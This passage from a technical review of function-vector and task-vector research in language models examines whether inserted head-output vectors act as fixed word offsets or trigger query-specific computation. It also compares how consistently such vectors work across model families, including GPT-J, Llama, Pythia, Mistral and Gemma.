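1. The model represents each word by a vector, such as $w$ for "big" and $w'$ for "small".
2. The antonym vector adds the same offset $v$ to every word.
3. The result is exactly the vector of the antonym.
4. If "small" is the opposite of "big", then "big" is the opposite of "small".

It follows that

$$w + v = w', \qquad w' + v = w$$

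Substituting the first equation into the second gives $w + 2v = w$, so $v = 0$ and the two words have the same vector. But GPT-J produces antonyms when researchers insert a single vector, so at least one premise must be false, and Todd and colleagues reject the second.

The same reasoning applies to longer cycles. If adding an offset $v$ moved each day of the week to the next, seven steps would lead back to the start, so $7v = 0$. For months, $12v$ would be 0. The table adds more queries to the earlier "Sunday" example from GPT-J, with the same two vectors inserted at the same layer.

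| Query | No vector | Next-item vector | Previous-item vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday | Sunday | Monday | Saturday |
| Monday | Tuesday | Tuesday | Sunday |
| December | December | January | November |
| January | January | February | December |
| z | z | a | y |

The step from December to January matters most, because an offset that meant "one month later" along a straight line would not lead back to January. These examples were selected, though, and the full task also includes numbers, which don't form a cycle.

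#### A looser version of the offset

The third premise is stricter than it needs to be, because the model only has to give the antonym the highest logit, not reach its vector exactly. Suppose that after "big" the model gives "big" a logit of 5 and "small" a logit of 2, and that after "small" these are reversed (all invented numbers). A fixed offset at the output adds some amount $a$ to the logit of "small" and $b$ to that of "big", whatever the query. Getting "small" from "big" requires $a$ to exceed $b$ by more than 3, and getting "big" from "small" requires $b$ to exceed $a$ by more than 3, so no fixed offset can do both.

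If we ignore normalisation, a fixed offset at the output can't produce antonyms in both directions when the model would otherwise repeat the query. This extension of the argument follows from how logits add and is not a published result.

The offset could succeed if the model already gave the antonym a higher logit than the query word, but gave an irrelevant token a higher logit than either. After "big", for example, the logits might be 5 for "small", 2 for "big" and 7 for "The". Adding 3 to every adjective would then make "small" the top prediction, and the same offset would produce "big" after "small" if the logits there followed a similar pattern. The antonym would have outranked the query word without the vector, which would only have raised both above the irrelevant token. Checking how GPT-J ranks both words before insertion would show how often this happens.

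The argument also applies only to what reaches the output. The function vector is a fixed offset at layer 9, but it could still signal "opposite" to later layers, which would combine that signal with the query word. Todd and colleagues believe this is what happens.

#### Antonyms as a special case

One simple way to combine a vector with a query is multiplication. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, analysed simplified transformers and proposed that an inserted task vector acts like a single worked example. If the vector supplies an example input $x_{\text{tv}}$ and output $y_{\text{tv}}$, the prediction for a query $x$ is proportional to

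$$\hat{y} = y_{\text{tv}}\,(x_{\text{tv}} \cdot x)$$

The query affects the length and sign of this prediction, but the prediction always lies on the line through $y_{\text{tv}}$. A task that must map $x$ to $y$ and $y$ to $x$ therefore needs both $x$ and $y$ on that line, with $y = \lambda x$ and $x = \lambda y$. Then $\lambda^2 = 1$, so $y$ is either $x$ or $-x$. Copying fits the first case, and antonyms could fit the second if the model represents opposites roughly as negatives of each other.

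Dong and colleagues tested the prediction in a Llama model with 7 billion parameters, using prompts that mixed both directions of a task. The table compares accuracy with ten examples to accuracy with a task vector.

| Two-way task | Ten examples | Task vector |
|---|---|---|
| Copy a letter | 100% | 98% |
| Antonym | 83% | 73% |
| Switch between upper and lower case | 100% | 55% |
| Switch between "go" and "going" | 80% | 41% |
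| Switch between singular and plural | 76% | 51% |

On the case task, the model with the vector produced the right letter, but the letter's case was almost random. Vectors for a single direction reached 91% for upper case and 99% for lower case, so the difficulty is in handling both directions.

Antonyms thus remain a counterexample to the fixed-offset explanation, but they may be an unusually easy two-way task. Dong and colleagues used whole-state vectors instead of sums of selected heads, and their theory describes a much simpler network than Llama. The theory can't explain a full cycle of seven days, because no sign flip returns to its starting point after exactly seven steps. If GPT-J's vectors work for every day of the week, later layers must do something more complicated than this multiplication.

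### Accuracy by injection layer

The other main argument comes from changing the layer where the vector is added. Function vectors work best in early and middle layers, and accuracy falls to near zero when Todd and colleagues add them in late ones. The drop occurs at about layer 20 to 25 of 40 in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and after layer 48 of 80 in the largest Llama 2. For the next-item and previous-item tasks, it occurs about two thirds of the way through the layers. The drop is sharpest in the largest models, even though the vectors work best in them. On the mostly extractive tasks in GPT-J, accuracy varies less with the layer.

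Todd and colleagues reason that the residual stream would carry a plain word offset to the output equally well from any layer. If anything, adding the offset at a late layer should work better, because fewer later operations could distort it. A vector that stops working when added near the end must therefore depend on processing that the remaining layers no longer do.

Nadaf reports a similar separation in newer models using average-difference vectors. The vectors worked best at layers 2 to 8, but the answer became readable with the logit lens only at layers 28 to 32. This leaves more than 20 layers in which the model could work out the answer, although the lens may miss answers that are already present in another form.

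The late drop has other possible causes. The residual stream usually grows with depth, so a vector of fixed length changes a late state proportionally less. Later layers might also have to convert the vector into a form the output layer can use, and that conversion could be the same for every query. In either case, late insertion would fail even if the vector didn't trigger a computation specific to the query.

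#### Word offsets in late layers

Real word offsets also work better at some layers than at others. *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) found them in the late layers of a 24-layer GPT-2. When the model has to name the capital of Poland, the state at the last token first decodes to "Poland". At layer 19, the MLP adds a vector that changes the decoded word to "Warsaw".

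To test whether this update would work elsewhere, Merullo and colleagues substituted it for the perceptron outputs in layers 18 to 23. Their new prompts repeated random words followed by a country, as in "table mug free China table mug free", and gave no hint that the task was to name a capital. The update made "Beijing" the model's top prediction. Across all the countries, the right capital came first 21.3% of the time. The right answer came first 53.5% of the time for capitalising and 7.8% for past tenses.

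These updates behave much like offsets. Adding the capitalising vector turns "brown" into "Brown", and subtracting it does the reverse. Merullo and colleagues found the mechanism only for one-to-one relations, such as the one between countries and their capital cities, and it was weaker in GPT-J for capital cities and past tenses.

As Todd and colleagues point out, these offsets have little or no effect in early layers, where function vectors work best. This weakens the premise that a word offset would work at any layer, but the contrast still supports their conclusion. An offset can work only once the query word is present in a form it can change into the answer. A function vector works before that point and fails after it, as one would expect if it specified which change the model should make.

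The two mechanisms could be consecutive steps. A function vector for capitals might lead a late perceptron to add the offset that turns "China" into "Beijing". If so, the model would still use word arithmetic, but the function vector would only select the operation, and the perceptron would supply the offset.

#### Vectors trained for late layers

The failure in late layers also depends on how researchers obtain the vector. Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, started from an arbitrary vector and adjusted it by gradient descent until the model gave the right answers on zero-shot prompts. In Llama 3.1 8B, trained vectors inserted at layer 16 of 32 averaged 83.5% accuracy on seven tasks, compared with 37.3% for function vectors. The trained vectors' accuracy fell with depth but remained well above zero in late layers. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence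 against a fixed depth beyond which a model can't use a task vector.

A vector trained for a late layer may not do the same thing as one inserted early. On film reviews, the late vectors decoded to task-related words, while the early ones decoded to unrelated tokens. Four of the seven tasks are classification tasks with few possible labels. On film reviews, for example, a late vector could do well by promoting "positive" and "negative" over all other tokens, if the model had already computed which of the two fits the review.

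Yang and colleagues' further experiments on film reviews support this reading. They fitted a single matrix $W$ that predicts how the final state changes when they insert a vector $\theta$:

$$h_L^{\text{with vector}} - h_L^{\text{without vector}} \approx W\theta$$

They then used $W$ to build a new vector meant to raise the logits of both labels. At most layers, it worked about as well as the trained vector. They also split $W$ into a rotation and a stretch. Vectors from early layers decoded to task-related words after the rotation, which suggests that later layers rotate them towards the labels. Vectors from late layers needed much less rotation.

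The predicted change is the same for every review, so the effect is a fixed offset at the output, even though it passes through many layers. Such an offset can work on reviews because the model doesn't need the vector to choose between the labels. It can't explain antonyms in both directions, for the reason given above. A vector may therefore act as a fixed offset on some tasks and trigger a query-specific computation on others.

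### Removing heads after insertion

A more direct test is to insert a vector and then disable the later components that are supposed to respond to it. Melissa Wessel ran this test on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*. The task uses arbitrary tokens in patterns of three. Under the ABA rule, the third token repeats the first, and under the ABB rule it repeats the second. With ten examples, the model completes 99% of the patterns correctly.

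Earlier research found three groups of heads that contribute to this. One group works at the examples and represents their tokens as abstract roles. At the last token, induction heads carry the rule and retrieval heads fetch the token that the rule requires. The induction heads here match abstract roles rather than repeated tokens. Wessel distinguished the last two groups by patching between pairs of prompts, using pairs with different rules but the same answer to find the induction heads, and pairs with the same rule but different answers to find the retrieval heads.

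Wessel built one vector for each rule by summing the average outputs of 29 heads on correctly answered ten-example prompts. The test prompts contained only the first two tokens of a pattern. Wessel multiplied the vector by 25 and added it before layer 12, then zeroed the outputs of either seven induction heads or nine retrieval heads at the last token. Each figure in the table comes from 200 prompts.

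| Intervention | ABA accuracy | ABB accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 11.0% |
| Function vector | 86.0% | 88.5% |
| Function vector, induction heads removed | 65.0% | 89.0% |
| Function vector, retrieval heads removed | 13.0% | 28.5% |
| Random vector of the same length | 0.0% | 0.5% |

Because the tokens differ from prompt to prompt, the averaged vector can't contain the answer, so it must lead the model to pick a token from the current prompt. It also determines which token the model picks, since the ABA vector makes the model repeat the first token and the ABB vector makes it repeat the second. A random vector of the same size isn't enough to produce this effect.

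Removing the retrieval heads eliminates most of the vector's effect, so the vector can't replace them. Removing the induction heads has no effect under the ABB rule and a moderate effect under ABA, so the vector can apparently replace most of what these heads contribute. This result is also a partial control, because it shows that removing several heads after inserting the vector doesn't always ruin performance. Wessel did not run a better control, which would be to remove nine random heads from the same layers as the retrieval heads.

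The strength of the insertion calls for some caution, because a vector 25 times its normal length may affect the retrieval heads in a way that ordinary examples don't. At its normal length, the vector raised ABA accuracy only from 1% to 2%. Accuracy reached 55% at ten times that length and 86% at 25 times, but fell to 21.5% at 100 times. Copying the heads' actual outputs from a ten-example prompt, without scaling, gave 56%.

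The answer in this task is also always in the prompt, so it is natural for attention heads to fetch it. The antonym and capital-city tasks require the model to produce a word that isn't in the prompt, so retrieval heads alone would not be enough.

### The part played by the perceptrons

Perceptrons are the obvious candidates for supplying such words. Merullo and colleagues removed them from the top layers of several models, then tested the models on copying a colour from the prompt and on copying and capitalising it. In BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, removing 24 perceptron layers lowered accuracy by 17 points on copying and by 73 points, to 1%, on capitalising. This shows that perceptrons matter for these tasks, but the experiment did not insert function vectors, so it does not show that perceptrons respond to them.

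Yang and colleagues' results seem to suggest the opposite. They passed a trained vector through the matrices of all the later attention heads, added up the results and inserted the sum in place of the original vector. This recovered much of the gain in accuracy, while a similar reconstruction based on perceptrons recovered much less. But the reconstruction from heads leaves out the query. If the perceptron reconstruction does too, it would miss any step in which a perceptron needs both the task and the query word.

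*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) proposes a circuit with such a step in a small transformer trained on sequences of states. In this circuit, attention averages information over the sequence into a task vector, which the last perceptron combines with the current state to predict the next state. Large language models might do something similar with a function vector and a query word, but a network trained on one artificial task is weak evidence that they do.

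Researchers could help answer this by applying Wessel's design to antonyms or capitals. They could insert the function vector while fixing the later perceptrons' last-token outputs at their normal zero-shot values, one group of layers at a time. If the right answer disappeared, the vector would work only when that group's outputs could change; otherwise, attention heads or other perceptrons would be enough.

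## How consistent the findings are across model families

Research on function vectors makes three separate claims: a few attention heads have a much higher average indirect effect (AIE) than the rest, those heads sit in the middle layers, and the sum of their average outputs restores much of a model's few-shot performance. One claim can hold for a model while another fails. For example, a few heads could have a much higher AIE than the rest without their outputs adding up to a working vector, or a working vector could require hundreds of heads.

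### The original five models

Todd and colleagues searched for function vector heads in GPT-J, GPT-NeoX and three sizes of Llama 2. The highest AIE of a single head is about 0.053 in GPT-J, 0.047 in Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and 0.037 in Llama 2 with 70 billion. The largest model's figure is 30% lower than GPT-J's, although it has more than eleven times as many heads. The drop should be much bigger if larger models spread a task evenly over their extra heads.

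Differences in the heads may not explain all of the drop. Without any intervention, Llama 2 70B answers more shuffled-label prompts correctly than GPT-J does, so restoring a head has less room to raise the probability of the right answer. Each model's AIE is also averaged over the tasks that model can do, so the three figures probably cover slightly different tasks.

The heads with the highest AIEs are mostly in the middle layers of all five models. GPT-NeoX differs slightly, with its top heads in layers 10 to 20 of 44.

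The performance of function vectors varies more across models than their location does. The English-to-French vector works poorly in GPT-NeoX and Llama 2 70B, although it still raises accuracy well above the zero-shot level. The Llama 2 70B result is odd because that model's vectors have the highest average accuracy on the six main tasks.

The results are similarly uneven on a set of harder tasks, in which the model must apply an operation to the last item in a list. If the list is "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France" and the task is to name the capital, the answer is "Paris". Todd and colleagues scored these tasks on all queries, including those the model gets wrong when given examples. Each cell in the table gives accuracy with the function vector and no examples, followed by accuracy with ten examples.

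| Operation on the last item | GPT-J | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 2% / 25% | 26% / 53% | 43% / 67% |
| Capitalise | 64% / 91% | 63% / 94% | 93% / 99% |
| Capitalise the first letter | 76% / 75% | 89% / 85% | 60% / 67% |
| Country to capital | 15% / 32% | 73% / 86% | 91% / 81% |
| English to French | 16% / 45% | 32% / 75% | 13% / 84% |
| Present to past | 18% / 89% | 22% / 96% | 93% / 98% |
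| Singular to plural | 28% / 90% | 43% / 89% | 69% / 98% |
| Product to company | 30% / 35% | 44% / 47% | 34% / 49% |

Results can differ as much within a model family as between families. The two Llama 2 models have the same basic design and nearly equal few-shot scores on past tenses, yet the vector reaches 22% in one and 93% in the other. On French, the larger model scores higher than the smaller one with examples but lower with the vector.

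Arithmetic on function vectors is even less consistent. Todd and colleagues tried to build the vector for the capital of the last country from three others:

$$v^{*}_{\text{last capital}} = v_{\text{last item}} + v_{\text{first capital}} - v_{\text{first item}}$$

Subtracting the vector for "copy the first item" from the vector for "capital of the first item" should leave the step from a country to its capital, which should then combine with "copy the last item". In GPT-J the composed vector reached 60%, compared with 15% for the vector taken directly from examples of the combined task and 32% for the model with the examples in its prompt. In Llama 2 13B the composed vector did much worse than the direct one (37% against 73%), and in Llama 2 70B the two were about equal (94% and 91%).

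### A test on 36 models

Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest test, in *Steering off Course*, on up to 36 models with 1.5 to about 70 billion parameters. They count 14 model families, mostly treating generations such as Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 as separate. Merging the generations leaves nine. They also tested the whole-state task vectors of Hendel and colleagues, and an unrelated method for making answers more factual.

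Da Silva and colleagues published function vector results for nine of their 11 tasks: antonyms, past tenses, capitals, and translation between English and each of French, German and Spanish, in both directions. As in the original work, they built the vectors from ten-example prompts and added them to zero-shot prompts at a single layer. They tested each vector on 50 word pairs.

They varied three settings. They tried every layer $\ell$, eight values for the number of heads $n$ (from 2 to 1,024), and eight values for a strength $\lambda$ by which they multiplied the vector (from 0.5 to 64). For each combination of model and task, they divided the best accuracy they found by the model's accuracy with five examples:

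$$R = \max_{n,\,\lambda,\,\ell} \; \frac{\text{accuracy with the vector}}{\text{accuracy with five examples}}$$

They also report results for "default" settings, which keep the strength at 1 and use either 2 or 16 heads in models with up to 14 billion parameters, and either 2 or 64 in larger ones. They still chose the best layer. The table gives the share of model-task pairs that reach each level of five-shot accuracy.

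| Method | At least 50% | At least 75% | At least 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, after the search | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Whole-state task vector, best layer | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

Whole-state vectors did better than function vectors with default settings, even when both methods used the best layer. The function vector did far better in Todd and colleagues' GPT-J comparison, but they added the average state to the existing one instead of replacing it. Da Silva and colleagues found that whole-state vectors worked reasonably well in all seven models they tested with 13 billion parameters or more.

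Da Silva and colleagues conclude that all the methods they tested are extremely brittle and depend on flawed assumptions about how models work. They found no clear pattern when they looked for a cause in the models' designs, including the number of layers and heads, vocabulary size and attention type.

### How much the low scores mean

The default settings put some models at a disadvantage. The next table compares the largest number of heads in the default test with the number in the original study. Percentages are shares of all heads in the model.

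| Model | Original study | Default settings of the later test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 10 (2.2%) | 16 (3.6%) |
| Llama 2 7B | 20 (2.0%) | 16 (1.6%) |
| Llama 2 13B | 50 (3.1%) | 16 (1.0%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 100 (2.0%) | 64 (1.3%) |

For models with about 7 billion parameters, using 16 heads instead of 20 is a small difference that would hardly matter if accuracy levels off as it does in GPT-J. The reduction is more serious for Llama 2 13B, which got less than a third of the original number of heads. Using fewer heads can explain part of the gap between the default and search results, but the default test covers many more small models than large ones.

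A difference in scoring might also seem to make the later results look worse. Todd and colleagues counted only queries that the model answers correctly with ten examples, while Da Silva and colleagues counted all queries. But dividing by few-shot accuracy corrects for the queries a model can't answer, and does so generously. Let $a$ be the share of queries that the model gets right with examples, $b$ the vector's accuracy on those queries, and $c$ its accuracy on the rest. If both studies used the same examples, the original score would be $b$, and the later one would be

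$$R = \frac{ab + (1-a)\,c}{a} = b + \frac{1-a}{a}\,c$$

which is never smaller than $b$. With $a = 0.8$, $b = 0.6$ and $c = 0.2$ (invented numbers), the original score would be 60% and the later one 65%. The later score also gives the vector credit for any query that the model would have answered correctly with no vector at all. So the scoring can't explain the low results.

The choice of threshold explains much more. Da Silva and colleagues count a vector as recovering few-shot performance if it reaches 90% of that performance. None of the six main tasks met that standard in the original zero-shot results for GPT-J. The list tasks allow a closer comparison because their scores are unfiltered. Of the 24 combinations in the table above, six (25%) reach 90% of ten-shot accuracy, with a seventh just short, and 14 (58%) reach half. The shares in the default test are similar, at 20% and 47%. The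 list tasks are harder and Todd and colleagues didn't pick the best layer for each, so the agreement is partly luck. Still, the 20% figure looks more like a stricter description of what the first study had already found than a failed replication.

The search results are harder to explain away, because the search favours the vectors. In a model with 32 layers and 1,024 heads, it covers 2,048 settings, and Da Silva and colleagues apparently chose the best one on the same 50 word pairs used for the final score. With so few pairs, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of almost six percentage points, and the highest of many noisy scores is usually too high. On new words, fewer than 52% of the combinations would probably reach the 90% mark. Even with this advantage, about a quarter of the combinations never reached half of five-shot accuracy, which shows real variation between models and tasks.

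### How many heads a task needs

The search also tests whether a few heads are enough, and in GPT-J they are. On the capitals task, a vector from only two heads came close to the best result that Da Silva and colleagues found for that model.

Mistral 7B v0.3 gave the opposite result on the same task. Vectors built from 64 heads had no useful effect. The vectors began to work at 128 heads, an eighth of the model's total, and kept improving up to 512, half the total. A sum over half the heads is closer to a whole-state vector than to the selective vector that Todd and colleagues had in mind.

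Da Silva and colleagues treat this as evidence against the idea that a few heads carry the task, at least for this model and task. But fewer heads might work at a greater strength, since adding heads usually makes the vector longer and the published plot covers only strengths from half to twice the normal one. The ranking could also miss important heads. If the heads that matter most in Mistral have effects only in combination, the search would rank them low, and the vector would start to work only once it had enough heads to include them. Trying another ranking in Mistral, such as the relevance-based one of Pham and colleagues, would help to decide between these explanations.

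Some evidence suggests that the ranking is responsible. In GPT-J, a few heads have high indirect effects on nearly every task, but Da Silva and colleagues found that the important heads in Llama 3.1 8B vary more from task to task. A single set of heads chosen by average indirect effect would then leave out some that matter for particular tasks. This fits Pham and colleagues' finding that ranking by indirect effect does worse than relevance-based ranking when tasks share one set of heads, but matches it when each task has its own.

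#### Translation out of English

In many models, vectors for translating into English work best with few heads, as do those for antonyms, past tenses and capitals, but vectors for translating out of English do badly with 2 to 32 heads and improve with 64 or 128. Da Silva and colleagues found that translating out of English was the only group of tasks on which many models still did poorly after the search.

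The same weakness appears in GPT-NeoX and Llama 2 70B in the original study, and in the small Gemma 2 model that Adler and colleagues tested. A different set of ten heads worked better on French in the Gemma 2 model, so the ranking of heads may again be part of the problem.

It isn't clear why translating out of English should be harder. One possibility is that the vector then has to specify the target language as well as the instruction to translate, while a model given a lone French word and a vector that only means "translate" would probably choose English anyway. If different heads carry those two pieces of information, a vector for translating out of English would need to include more heads.

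#### Base and post-trained models

Function vectors work better on average in models further trained to follow instructions or hold conversations than in their base models. The advantage is greatest where the base model does badly, and it grows with the number of heads. Da Silva and colleagues suggest that this extra training may spread access to the task over more heads, but they stress that results vary widely around the average.

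Whole-state vectors, by contrast, work less well after post-training. Post-training seems to change which parts of the internal state a researcher can move to a new prompt. It doesn't simply make models easier or harder to steer, because the tasks and the pairs of models are largely the same for both kinds of vector.

### Pythia and GPT-2

Yin and Steinhardt tested seven Pythia models, four sizes of GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B. In every model, they defined function vector heads as the top 2% of heads by AIE, which is one head in the smallest Pythia model and about 24 in the largest GPT-2.

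All 12 models rely on high-AIE heads for few-shot tasks, but how much these heads matter compared with induction heads depends on model size. In Pythia with 70 million parameters, removing either kind reduced few-shot performance by a similar amount. In larger models, removing the high-AIE heads reduced it more, and the gap grew with scale.

The size of the AIEs follows no such trend. AIEs were highest in the Pythia models with 1 and 1.4 billion parameters and very low in the smallest Pythia model and Llama 2 7B. The Llama 2 result is surprising because Todd and colleagues found a top AIE in that model only slightly below GPT-J's. The two studies averaged over different sets of tasks, so comparing models using AIEs from different papers is unreliable.

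Yin and Steinhardt also built a function vector for each of 40 tasks and added it to shuffled-label prompts at a third of the model's depth. In 11 of the 12 models, all except Pythia 2.8B, this restored most of the accuracy the model has with correct examples.

They suggest that head width, the number of values each head works with, might explain both results. The width is 80 in Pythia 2.8B, and 256 and 128 in the two Pythia models with the highest AIEs. But other models on their list are evidence against this explanation. Pythia 6.9B has narrower heads than Pythia 2.8B relative to its parameter count (128 for 6.9 billion parameters, against 80 for 2.8 billion), yet its vector works. The vector also works in the largest GPT-2, whose heads have a width of only 64.

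Across these 12 models, the effects of single heads don't reliably predict the effect of their sum. Llama 2 7B has low AIEs, but its vector restores most of the accuracy. The vector for Pythia 2.8B fails even though that model's AIEs aren't unusually low.

### Llama 3, Qwen and Gemma 2

There is good evidence that a few heads stand out in newer models. *Causality ≠ Invariance* reports that, in two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, most heads have an AIE near zero and a small number have clearly larger effects. The removal tests in *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* support this, although they cover only one kind of task.

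How well the vectors work in these models depends on the test. Yang and colleagues found that function vectors in Llama 3.1 8B reached a little less than half the accuracy the model reached when given eight examples. But most of their tasks were classification tasks, and function vectors had already failed in GPT-J on one of these, labelling film reviews.

Results vary widely among the Gemma 2 models. The 27-billion-parameter model did especially badly in Da Silva and colleagues' test, while OLMo 2 did reasonably well. Without a search over layer and strength, like the one in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, a researcher could easily conclude that a model has no usable function vector when the vector is only too weak or added at the wrong layer.

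The evidence for Qwen3 comes from Pham and colleagues' work on the 4-billion-parameter version. They used written instructions, so their results are weak evidence of how well the standard method, which uses examples and shuffled labels, would work in that model.

### Where the heads sit

The location of the heads is the most consistent finding across model families. Yin and Steinhardt found them slightly deeper than induction heads, which lie in the early-middle layers. The locations already given for heads in GPT-NeoX, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 70B and the small Gemma 2 model fall roughly between a quarter and 60% of the model's depth. GPT-J's head 24-6 is well outside that range, so most of the heads, but not all, are in the middle layers.

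Da Silva and colleagues found that the best layer for inserting the vector varies widely across models and tasks, and that some vectors fail at every layer. This weakens the advice to insert the vector at about a third of the model's depth, but doesn't conflict with the evidence about where the heads are.

### Other kinds of model

All of Da Silva and colleagues' models are dense, so every token passes through all of the model's weights. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many perceptrons. The attention heads usually work as they do in dense models, so the search for function vector heads could run unchanged. The effect of inserting the vector is harder to predict, because the vector alters the state that determines which perceptrons process the token. If the later perceptrons help carry out the task, the vector might work only when it sends the token to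 the right ones.

The search is also harder to apply to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. It depends on the probability of the answer as the next token, which is a poor guide to the model's eventual answer if the model first writes several hundred tokens of reasoning. Researchers could make the model answer immediately, but they would then be studying it in an unusual mode. Otherwise they would have to decide which generated tokens to examine for the task representation.

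Outside researchers cannot use the method on closed models, because it requires reading and changing internal activations. The largest model in these comparisons has 72 billion parameters.

The table sets out the results for each claim.

| Claim | Models tested | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A few heads stand out | GPT-J, GPT-NeoX, Llama 2 (three sizes) | Yes, with a highest AIE of 0.053 in GPT-J and 0.037 in Llama 2 70B |
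| A few heads stand out | Pythia (seven sizes), GPT-2 (four sizes), Llama 2 7B | Removing the top heads lowers accuracy in all 12, but AIEs are very low in Pythia 70M and Llama 2 7B |
| A few heads stand out | Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 (two sizes each) | Yes, with most AIEs near zero |
| A few heads are enough for a working vector | Up to 36 models from 14 families | Often, but Mistral 7B v0.3 needs at least 128 for capitals, and translation out of English generally needs 64 or more |
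| The heads sit in the middle layers | GPT-J, GPT-NeoX, Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Pythia, GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B | Mostly, with a few heads much later |
| The vector restores performance | GPT-J, GPT-NeoX, Llama 2 70B | 57% to 84% on six zero-shot tasks, counting only queries the model can answer with examples |
| The vector restores performance | Pythia, GPT-2, Llama 2 7B | Most of the accuracy on shuffled-label prompts, except in Pythia 2.8B |
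| The vector restores performance | Up to 36 models from 14 families | At least half of five-shot accuracy in 47% of model-task pairs with default settings and 76% after a search |
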